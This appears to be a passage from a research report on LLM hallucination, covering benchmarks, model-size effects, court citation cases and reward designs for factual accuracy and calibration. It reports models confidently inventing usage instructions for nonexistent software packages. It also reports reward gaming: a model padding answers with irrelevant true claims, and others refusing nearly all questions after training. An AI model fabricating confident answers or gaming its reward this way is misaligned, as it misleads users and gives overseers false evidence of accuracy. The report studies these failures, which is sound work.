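The kinds of errors models make also change as models improve. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each. Every request named three details to include, which for Robin Williams were his occupation, place of birth and children.

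The first check compares the whole answer with a description of the subject. An answer that differs too much from the description counts as being about the wrong subject. Only answers that pass go on to the second check, which looks for the three details.

The wrong-subject rate fell from about 55% for models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters to about 12% for the larger proprietary models. The wrong-detail rate fell from about 52% to 27%. Robertson and colleagues conclude that larger models are good at working out what to discuss but still struggle with precise facts.

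The comparison probably understates the improvement in details, because the second check covered different subjects for the two groups of models. For small models, it covered mostly subjects they recognised, while for better models it also covered more obscure ones, whose details are harder to get right. The check also counts a missing detail as wrong, so the 27% includes omissions as well as false statements.

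Among answers that passed the first check, the share with two or three wrong details fell from 53% to 19%, while the share with exactly one rose from about 34% to 40%. An answer that gets the person, occupation and birthplace right but the children wrong is much more accurate than a biography of someone else, but readers are less likely to question it.

The companies don't disclose the sizes of their proprietary models, so this comparison mixes the effects of size and training. The automatic checks also make mistakes, matching human judgments 79% of the time on subjects and 88% on details.

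### Names of things that do not exist

A model can avoid a false answer about an unfamiliar subject by saying that it doesn't recognise the name. Size helps much less with this. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some were mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named software that doesn't exist. The table gives the share of requests for which models made up solutions. The last column covers packages for npm, the main library of JavaScript software, and for the language Rust.

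| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent software | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test with 671 billion parameters, made up instructions for all 22 of the nonexistent npm and Rust packages. For example, when a user on a deadline needed the npm package dotenv-vault-lite, it replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

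The user supplied the false package name in these requests, so the 85% measures how often large models accept a false premise and fill in the details, not how often they bring up imaginary packages in ordinary programming. This is still dangerous, because an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install the package.

The different results for impossible tasks and imaginary packages make sense. A model can recognise many impossible tasks from well-known theorems, which larger models are better at storing. Whether a package exists is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, and no web page lists every unused name. Models recognised a misspelled package name 86% of the time, since a misspelling resembles something they have seen, but they treated a well-formed imaginary npm name as real 94% of the time.

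OpenAI's two gpt-oss models differ mainly in size, so they allow a fairly clean comparison. The 20B and 120B versions both made up solutions to 46% of the impossible requests overall. The larger model did slightly better on theory (26%, compared with 30%) and no better on imaginary software (80%, compared with 79%). MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, accepted only half of the imaginary npm and Rust packages, so large models do not necessarily have a high rate.

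Dasu and colleagues found that the wording of a request also affected how often models made up solutions. They did so for 64% of requests for internal documentation but 43% of requests from someone learning the language. The models had no access to the package libraries. A coding assistant of any size would avoid most of these errors if it looked up every name before using it.

Models of similar size can differ widely in how often they abstain from answering questions about things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this with more than 60,000 imaginary terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", made by recombining parts of real ones. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain on 7.3% of the questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. Models that abstained more on imaginary concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of Llama's advantage is general caution. In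 further tests, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Models also failed more often when a question assumed that the concept existed. On average, they failed on 16.2% of questions asking whether a concept existed and 33.4% of questions asking what it meant.

The abstention rates that Robertson and colleagues measured also show no clear relationship to model size. Llama 3.1 abstained on 31% of their questions at 8 billion parameters and 38% at 405 billion, but Llama 3.3 70B abstained on only 6%. GPT-5 abstained on 10% and its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, on 50%. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) reports that among models that answer questions about images, larger ones abstained more reliably within a family, but not across families. Training seems to affect abstention more than size does.

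### How the denominator changes the result

The same results can support opposite conclusions depending on the denominator. In the table below, the middle column gives each study's total failure rate, and the right column gives a ratio calculated from the same data.

| Comparison | Total failures | A ratio from the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, Llama 8B and 405B | References not fully verified: 70% → 28% | Of these, not rejected outright: 40% → 54% |
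| Robertson and colleagues, small and large models | Answers with at least one wrong detail: 87% → 59% | Of these, only one wrong detail: 39% → 68% |
| Chakrabarti, Qwen3 1.7B and 32B | Claims unsupported at the end: 95% → 45% | Relative rise during the answer: 6% → 230% |

Total failures fall in every row while the ratio rises, so a higher ratio does not mean that the larger model makes more false statements. The first two ratios suggest that the remaining errors are more often close to the truth. However, the references not rejected outright include some that the checker could not settle, and when people examined a sample of these, most were fake. The third ratio shows that a good opening is weaker evidence about the rest of the answer when a larger model writes it.

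Zhou and colleagues' result differs because wrong answers also rose as a share of all answers. The older base models often gave no usable answer, so learning to respond added wrong answers along with right ones. Modern chatbots nearly always respond in the expected form, so most of the fall in avoidance had already happened in the models Smith and colleagues tested. In their test, better recall directly reduced the number of invented references.

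Across these studies, larger models generally recall more facts, recognise more subjects and notice more impossible tasks. Among post-trained models, larger ones also tend to have lower calibration error, mainly because they make fewer mistakes. Size does not reliably make a model abstain, question a plausible name or stay accurate to the end of a long answer. When choosing a model whose answers will go unchecked, the most important measure is wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the answers will be checked, the kind of error also matters, since a single wrong detail in an otherwise sound biography takes longer to find than a biography of the wrong person.

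## Released models from 2025 to 2026

Companies replace their leading models every few months, and outside testers test each new one on the same questions. The results cover the models people use, including large proprietary ones whose developers don't disclose their size or training method. They are fairly good evidence of whether errors became more or less common, but much weaker evidence of why the rate changed.

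### o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI published figures that many people read as a sign that newer models were getting worse. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, a test OpenAI developed that asks for facts about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. All three models reason at length before answering.

o3 was also more accurate than o1, with 59% right compared with 47%. If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers per 100 than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, and it left only 8 questions unanswered where o1 left 37. OpenAI's own explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate ones and more inaccurate ones. This does not explain o4-mini, which got only 36% right. It is a smaller model and probably just knew less.

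Results on AA-Omniscience, the test of hard factual questions described earlier, support the same conclusion. In Jackson and colleagues' results as of March 2026, o3 got 38% of the questions right and about 54% wrong, while o1 got 35% right and 45% wrong.

### AA-Omniscience since November 2025

When Jackson and colleagues launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro soon became the fourth of 40 models to do so, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led on accuracy by 14 percentage points, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of abstaining or answering partially.

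The table follows some of the leading models from there. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones and may be a few points off.

| Date | Test version | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ≈31% | 48% | 5 |
| Nov 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | ≈40% | 88% | 13 |
| Mar 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | ≈22% | 50% | 33 |
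| Apr 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | ≈37% | ≈86% | 20 |
| Sep 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 92% | – |
| Sep 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 51% | – |
| Sep 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | ≈24% | ≈73% | 43 |
| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 |
| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |
| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | – | under 5% | 4% | – |
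| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 59% | – |

Artificial Analysis changed the questions for version 1.1 in October 2026, so the version 1.1 rows can't be compared with the earlier ones. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 51%.

Within version 1, the highest share of right answers rose from 39% among the models tested at launch to 67% ten months later, and the best net score rose from 5 to 44. Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, although its hallucination rate was about 25 points higher. There were fewer questions it didn't get right, but it gave wrong answers to most of them instead of declining to answer.

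News reports have sometimes mixed up these figures. The Decoder gives GPT-5.1 a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, but Jackson and colleagues report those figures for GPT-5. A model with those figures would get about 49% of the questions wrong and score −10, yet GPT-5.1 scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' own pages are the better source, though they also contain errors. Its March 2026 page lists Claude 4.1 Opus as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 0%, but the model's rate at launch was 48%. The model is absent from the detailed figures on the same page, so the zero is probably a missing value.

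The table lists models from two companies in order of release, using the detailed figures from that page. All were run on the same version of the test, and the column of wrong answers is calculated.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 35% | 45% | 69% |
| o3 | 38% | 54% | 87% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 38% | 32% | 51% |
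| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 44% | 45% | 80% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (extra-high effort) | 52% | 42% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% |

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models has not moved steadily in one direction. It fell by 31 points with GPT-5.1, then rose by nearly as much with GPT-5.2 a month later. The apparent trend therefore depends on which models one compares, since the rate improved greatly from o3 to GPT-5.1 but worsened from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.3 Codex.

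Google's last step is the most informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro knew about as many answers as Gemini 3 Pro, but gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Those 18 became abstentions or partial answers. A company can evidently make a model much less inclined to guess without costing it any noticeable amount of knowledge. (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives the fall in the hallucination rate as 38 points. The March figures make it 41, because Gemini 3 Pro's own rate had moved from 88% to 91% since launch. Differences of two or three points between models mean little.)

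OpenAI made a similar change in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%. These figures imply that the number of wrong answers fell by more than 45%, whatever the exact accuracy.

On AA-Briefcase, the test of office work described earlier, GPT-6 Astra met more of the requirements than its predecessor. Judges rated its analysis higher but its presentation lower, and GPT-5.6 Sol still had the highest presentation rating of any model. The newer model was more reliable but looked less polished, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap between fluency and reliability were widening. This is only one release, and the presentation ratings come from documents while the hallucination rate comes from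 short answers.

By November 2026, the leading models differed more in how readily they guessed than in their factual knowledge. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 68% of questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. On these figures, Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.53 times as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-6.2 Astra also combines high accuracy with frequent guessing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on version 1.1.

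### Parameter count

Jackson and colleagues found a clear association between parameter count and accuracy among models with published sizes, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The March 2026 figures for Google's Gemma 3 family show both results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 1% | 32% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4% | 81% | 84% |
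| Gemma 3 4B | 8% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 78% | 90% |

The smallest model has by far the lowest hallucination rate but answers almost no questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, another model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate of all in September 2026, at 1%. A low rate therefore means little without an accuracy figure. Llama 3.1's rates also show no clear trend with size, at 42% for 8 billion parameters, 75% for 70 billion and, at launch, 51% for 405 billion. As in the controlled size comparisons, greater size improved recall much more dependably than abstention.

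The evidence that size raises accuracy comes almost entirely from open models. Artificial Analysis took Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy as a sign that it was very large. That is a reasonable guess, but a size estimated from accuracy can't be used as evidence that size raises accuracy.

### Long conversations with citations

AA-Omniscience tests only short answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested conversations closer to professional use in *HalluHard*. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model, playing the user, then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every request included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

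A language model checked each answer by splitting it into claims and searching the web for each cited source, reading full texts and PDFs where it could. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. In one example, an answer cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. For programming, Fan and colleagues counted failures by response rather than by claim, and a response failed if it used a package, function or argument that does not exist.

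The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, or of responses in the case of programming.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 79 | 73 | 37 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
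| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 84 | 86 | 32 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 93 | 96 | 63 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

Newer and larger models did better on HalluHard. GPT-5.2's failure rate was 13 percentage points lower than GPT-5's, though the two had almost the same hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated much less than Claude Opus 4.5 on AA-Omniscience (26% compared with 60%) because it abstained so often, but it did much worse than Opus on HalluHard. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain far more on short questions than in long answers, so a model that abstains often may lose its advantage when asked for an essay with references.

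Web search helped a great deal on average, but it made no real difference to GPT-5.2 on law, and Opus did slightly worse with it on programming. It also changed the kind of error models made. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separate failure rates for references and content. Subtracting reference failures from total failures leaves the failed claims that cite a real source.

| Model | Wrong or invented reference, per 100 claims | Genuine source that doesn't support the claim, per 100 claims |
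|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28 | 47 |
| The same with web search | 6 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 45 |
| The same with web search | 7 | 23 |

Search eliminated most of GPT-5.2's bad references but barely reduced how often it misreported its sources. In most of the remaining failures, the cited paper exists, so a reader would have to read it to find the error. These errors occurred partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so better access to documents might prevent many of them.

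More reasoning did not reliably reduce failures. In law, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus's rate stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more opportunities for error. In the three subjects that required citations, failures became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, the failure rate fell in later turns because the conversations narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

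In a separate set of 350 short questions, the models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure papers because these, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training data. This seems to conflict with Dasu and colleagues' finding that open models treated most imaginary software packages as real. Package names are short and formulaic, so imaginary ones may look more familiar than imaginary paintings do.

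These percentages are not everyday error rates, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure material. Half of their research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. They note that GPT-5 family models can have error rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, an easier test of long answers, even without web search. The automatic checker disagreed with human annotators on about 12% of its content verdicts, although the two annotators disagreed with each other on 7.5%. The annotators checked only about 120 claims, all from research questions.

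### Asking the same thing every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. The charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic matters.

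Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind any of the sensitive questions. The recurring faults were presenting old figures or policies as current and giving a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases a model was clearly inconsistent from one day to the next, and one stopped giving a coherent answer.

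Most benchmarks would miss the last fault because they ask each question only once. They would also tend to miss the second, because a rule stated without its exceptions can be true for many readers but wrong for a reader in Scotland. But 22 questions chosen for their public importance can't establish a general error rate, and there is no earlier report to compare the results with. Full Fact plans further assessments over the following year, which could show a trend if it keeps the questions the same.

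### Invented citations in court

Court decisions record cases in which a false but well-written answer got past its first reader. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that do not exist. The list generally excludes mere accusations, but it includes a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

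The list has grown quickly. The first count below comes from Willison's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the second from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the third from Charlotin's own page. Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI, copied the fourth from the same page.

| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous count |
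|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | about 712 | about 3 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 | 5 to 7 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4 to 5 |

The growing number of court decisions doesn't show that models became less accurate. That number depends on how many people use AI to prepare filings, how often it invents something, how often the person filing fails to check, and how often an opponent or judge notices and the court writes about it. If use quadruples and the error rate halves, the number of decisions doubles if nothing else changes. Courts have also learned what to look for since the first widely reported incident in 2023. The slightly slower growth since April 2026 doesn't show that models improved either, because Charlotin adds decisions as they come to light and the recent count may be incomplete.

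The cases can rarely be linked to particular models. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that most decisions up to December 2025 did not identify the model. Those that did named general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but also specialist legal products and the writing aid Grammarly. Fabricated citations were the most common fault, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. This may be partly because fabrications are easier to detect, since a judge can establish in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to see that it was misrepresented. HalluHard's results suggest that search would shift errors towards misrepresented precedents, which courts are slower to catch.

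### Why a new release doesn't reveal the cause

Companies usually change several things at once in a new release and rarely say which. Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-constant accuracy suggests that Google changed the model's answering behavior more than its factual knowledge. Possible causes include training that rewarded abstaining, better reasoning about uncertainty, and closer adherence to the test's instruction to say when it can't answer. Ordinary users don't give that instruction, so the model may guess more in everyday use.

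A single model's results can vary widely with its reasoning setting. In the March 2026 results, GPT-5.2 got 38% of the questions right and 38% wrong at medium effort. At extra-high effort it got 44% right and 45% wrong, and its hallucination rate rose from 61% to 80%. GPT-5.1's hallucination rate fell from 90% without reasoning to 51% at high effort. Comparing two releases at different settings can therefore show a large change that has nothing to do with training. Some entries may also include answers from more than one model. Jackson and colleagues list Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the questions.

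The test may also slightly favour later models. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that leading models of the time found hard, so a question those models happened to miss was more likely to be kept. This would lower their scores but not those of later models. Training on leaked questions seems a less likely explanation for the gains. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions, and when it compared 86 models' net scores on published and private questions in version 1.1, scores on the published questions were only 0.2 points lower on average.

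Separating these causes would require testing a model before and after each training stage. Developers of open models sometimes release these intermediate versions, but the companies whose models top these tables generally do not.

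## Trials of training for accuracy and honest confidence

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by rewarding models during training for making true claims, stating their confidence accurately or declining to answer. These trials also help to show what causes the gap. If the same model guesses less or states its confidence more accurately when trained on the same questions with a different reward, the usual reward must be part of the cause.

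### Rewards for true claims

To reward a long answer for accuracy, software checks whether each claim is supported, as FActScore does, and a formula turns the counts into a score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated the training for five published methods of making models more factual. In this list, S is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims.

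- FLAME, on requests for facts, favours answers with a higher S ÷ T.
- FactAlign labels an answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. It also labels individual sentences.
- FactGRPO uses a reward of S ÷ (1 + T), plus up to 0.1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference answer. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer to a short question, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It has further terms for format and for true statements in the reasoning.
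- FAITH estimates from repeated samples whether the model knows the answer and adds the estimate to the prompt. The reward, from −2 to 2, depends on this estimate.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each of the five results with its original setup, and none fully replicated. FLAME's accuracy gain did replicate, with a biography score of 54.2 compared with the published 47.9. But an AI judge preferred its answers to those of the standard version only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%, so its answers were less helpful in this trial. A newer judge and substitutes for unreleased reward models may explain some of the difference. FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, but when Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with the method, leaving out its general preference data, that model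 got worse.

KnowRL's released model declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10%, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Its score still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score covers only attempted questions. The reward makes this outcome likely. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong answer loses 1, and declining earns 1. An attempt with a chance p of being right therefore earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than declining earns only when p is above two thirds. Four of the five retraining runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. The run that avoided this combined preliminary fine-tuning with a low learning rate.

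Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gave the resulting models the same tests. The column of wrong answers is calculated from the other figures.

| Training | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, abstained | TruthfulQA, right | Claims per biography | Biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
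| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

No method brought a substantial improvement, and two did serious damage. The FAITH model attempted every SimpleQA question and got 95% of them wrong. It had been trained on short answers to quiz questions, and its biographies had shrunk to about three words. FactGRPO more than tripled the number of wrong answers on SimpleQA. Its one significant gain was a 0.017 rise in the F1 score for biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. This gain disappeared when Amatya and colleagues raised K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, from 20 to 23.

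FactGRPO's reward can also rise when an answer becomes less useful. Suppose 5 of an answer's 10 claims are supported, which makes the main term 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45. Adding ten true statements about something else raises it to 15 ÷ 21 = 0.71. An answer that only admits ignorance contains no claims and gets zero. One model trained this way scored 0.93 on this term when asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones.

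It is less clear that training made the model add such filler. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, the lowest rate among the methods that produced long answers, and the reward barely rose over 400 training steps. Other rewards had different faults. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, FLAME's reward was higher for the original model's answers than for those of the model trained with FLAME. They conclude that the rewards depend more on length, format or brevity than on the accuracy that benchmarks measure.

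The comparison was a weak test of how well these methods can work. Amatya and colleagues trained each model once, changed only a small set of added parameters, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training. Most of the changes they saw came from the fine-tuning before the reward was applied. When they used Wikipedia instead of web search as evidence, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, and FactGRPO significantly outperformed the original model. Two people also checked 300 claims. Where they agreed on the label, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

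A reward can discourage very short answers by counting what an answer leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight answers to each question from a base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and turned the supported ones into a checklist. The reward includes two scores based on the list:

recall = items stated correctly ÷ all items on the list

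precision = items stated correctly ÷ (items stated correctly + items contradicted)

If the list has ten items, an answer that states six correctly, contradicts two and omits two has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.75. An answer that correctly states only one item has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1. A small model trained for the task estimates whether claims outside the list are true, so padding an answer with true claims could still raise that part of the reward. A penalty for length and a small reward for general quality are meant to keep answers readable.

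Li and colleagues report that rewards based on FActScore consistently raised precision but lowered recall, while their own rewards gave the best balance of the two on four tests of long answers. Amatya and colleagues did not include this method among the five they retrained.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

A reward for confidence needs only a right answer to compare with, so it avoids the problems of extracting and checking claims. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number. Their reward, which they call RLCR, is:

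reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. The table compares a confident answer with a doubtful one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if wrong | Reward if right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.90 | 1.00 |
| 20% | −0.04 | 0.36 |

An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would give both wrong answers zero, but the Brier term penalizes the confident one far more. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, stating 95% confidence earns −0.52 on average, while stating 20% earns 0.04.

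Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, an answer that has a chance p of being right scores p² on average if the model states p as its confidence, so a more accurate answer always has a higher expected score. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the Brier score and similar bounded scores, but not for the logarithmic score. Under that score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would get about −0.31 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

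Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on one kind of question and tested it on others. Questions in HotpotQA require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other kinds | ECE, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
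| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term after a fine-tuning stage | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Because the starting model and questions were the same, this is good evidence that much of the overconfidence after ordinary training comes from the reward. The gain was smaller on other kinds of question, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, about half that of the model trained on correctness alone but still large. The models also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Fine-tuning the mathematics model first on examples of uncertainty analysis improved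 its calibration further, but lowered its accuracy on other kinds of question by seven points.

The prompt that asked for an analysis of uncertainty accounted for little of this improvement. Adding it to the model trained only on correctness lowered that model's HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained with the Brier term raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Damani and colleagues didn't measure fluency, so the main known drawback for users is the longer response.

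### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 AIME competition, the model got 32.8% of problems right, compared with 40.0% after training on correctness alone. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, the figures were 26.7% and 32.0%.

They attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. A model can lower its average confidence by giving its confident answers less often, but those answers are also more likely to be right than its others. For an overconfident model, a training step that improves calibration can therefore reduce accuracy. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best final result rather than the steps towards it.

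Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, applies different rewards to different parts of one response. The tokens of the reasoning and answer are rewarded only for correctness. The tokens that state the confidence get:

confidence reward = −|confidence − target|

The target is a weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. If two of the eight are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for a wrong answer and 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 for a right one.

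The table gives averages over five mathematics tests, with every model stating its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

On average, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point in this comparison, so the AIME result overstates the usual loss. The separation seems to help, since removing it made both accuracy and calibration worse. But DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. If the model in the example can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, it gets a higher reward for stating 12.5% than the true 25%, because the lower target applies three times out of four. The method worked well despite this flaw. Ma and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, then did the same with programming,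 so they didn't show whether the gain carries over to biographies or other factual questions.

### Softer targets in instruction tuning

Label smoothing reduces overconfidence in instruction tuning, without any reward. Normally the training target gives all the probability to the next token in the example response. Label smoothing takes a small share β from that token and spreads it over all K possible tokens:

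new target = (1 − β) × old target + β ÷ K

At β = 0.1, the target probability for the token in the example is slightly more than 90%, so training now penalizes a model for being overconfident if it assigns that token 99.9%.

Huang and colleagues added this to the instruction tuning that had made their three models overconfident. Calibration error on GlobalMMLU fell in all six combinations of model and training data. The largest drop was from 0.317 to 0.044, for Gemma 2 2B trained on OpenHermes, and the smallest was from 0.053 to 0.043, for Mistral 7B on the same data. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Calibration also improved in Yoruba, which was absent from the training data.

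Smoothing changes token probabilities, which most users never see. It lowers the target probability for every token by the same proportion, so it gives the model no information about which facts it doesn't know. The tests were all multiple choice, and Huang and colleagues didn't check whether the smoothed models wrote less fluently.

### Rewards for abstention

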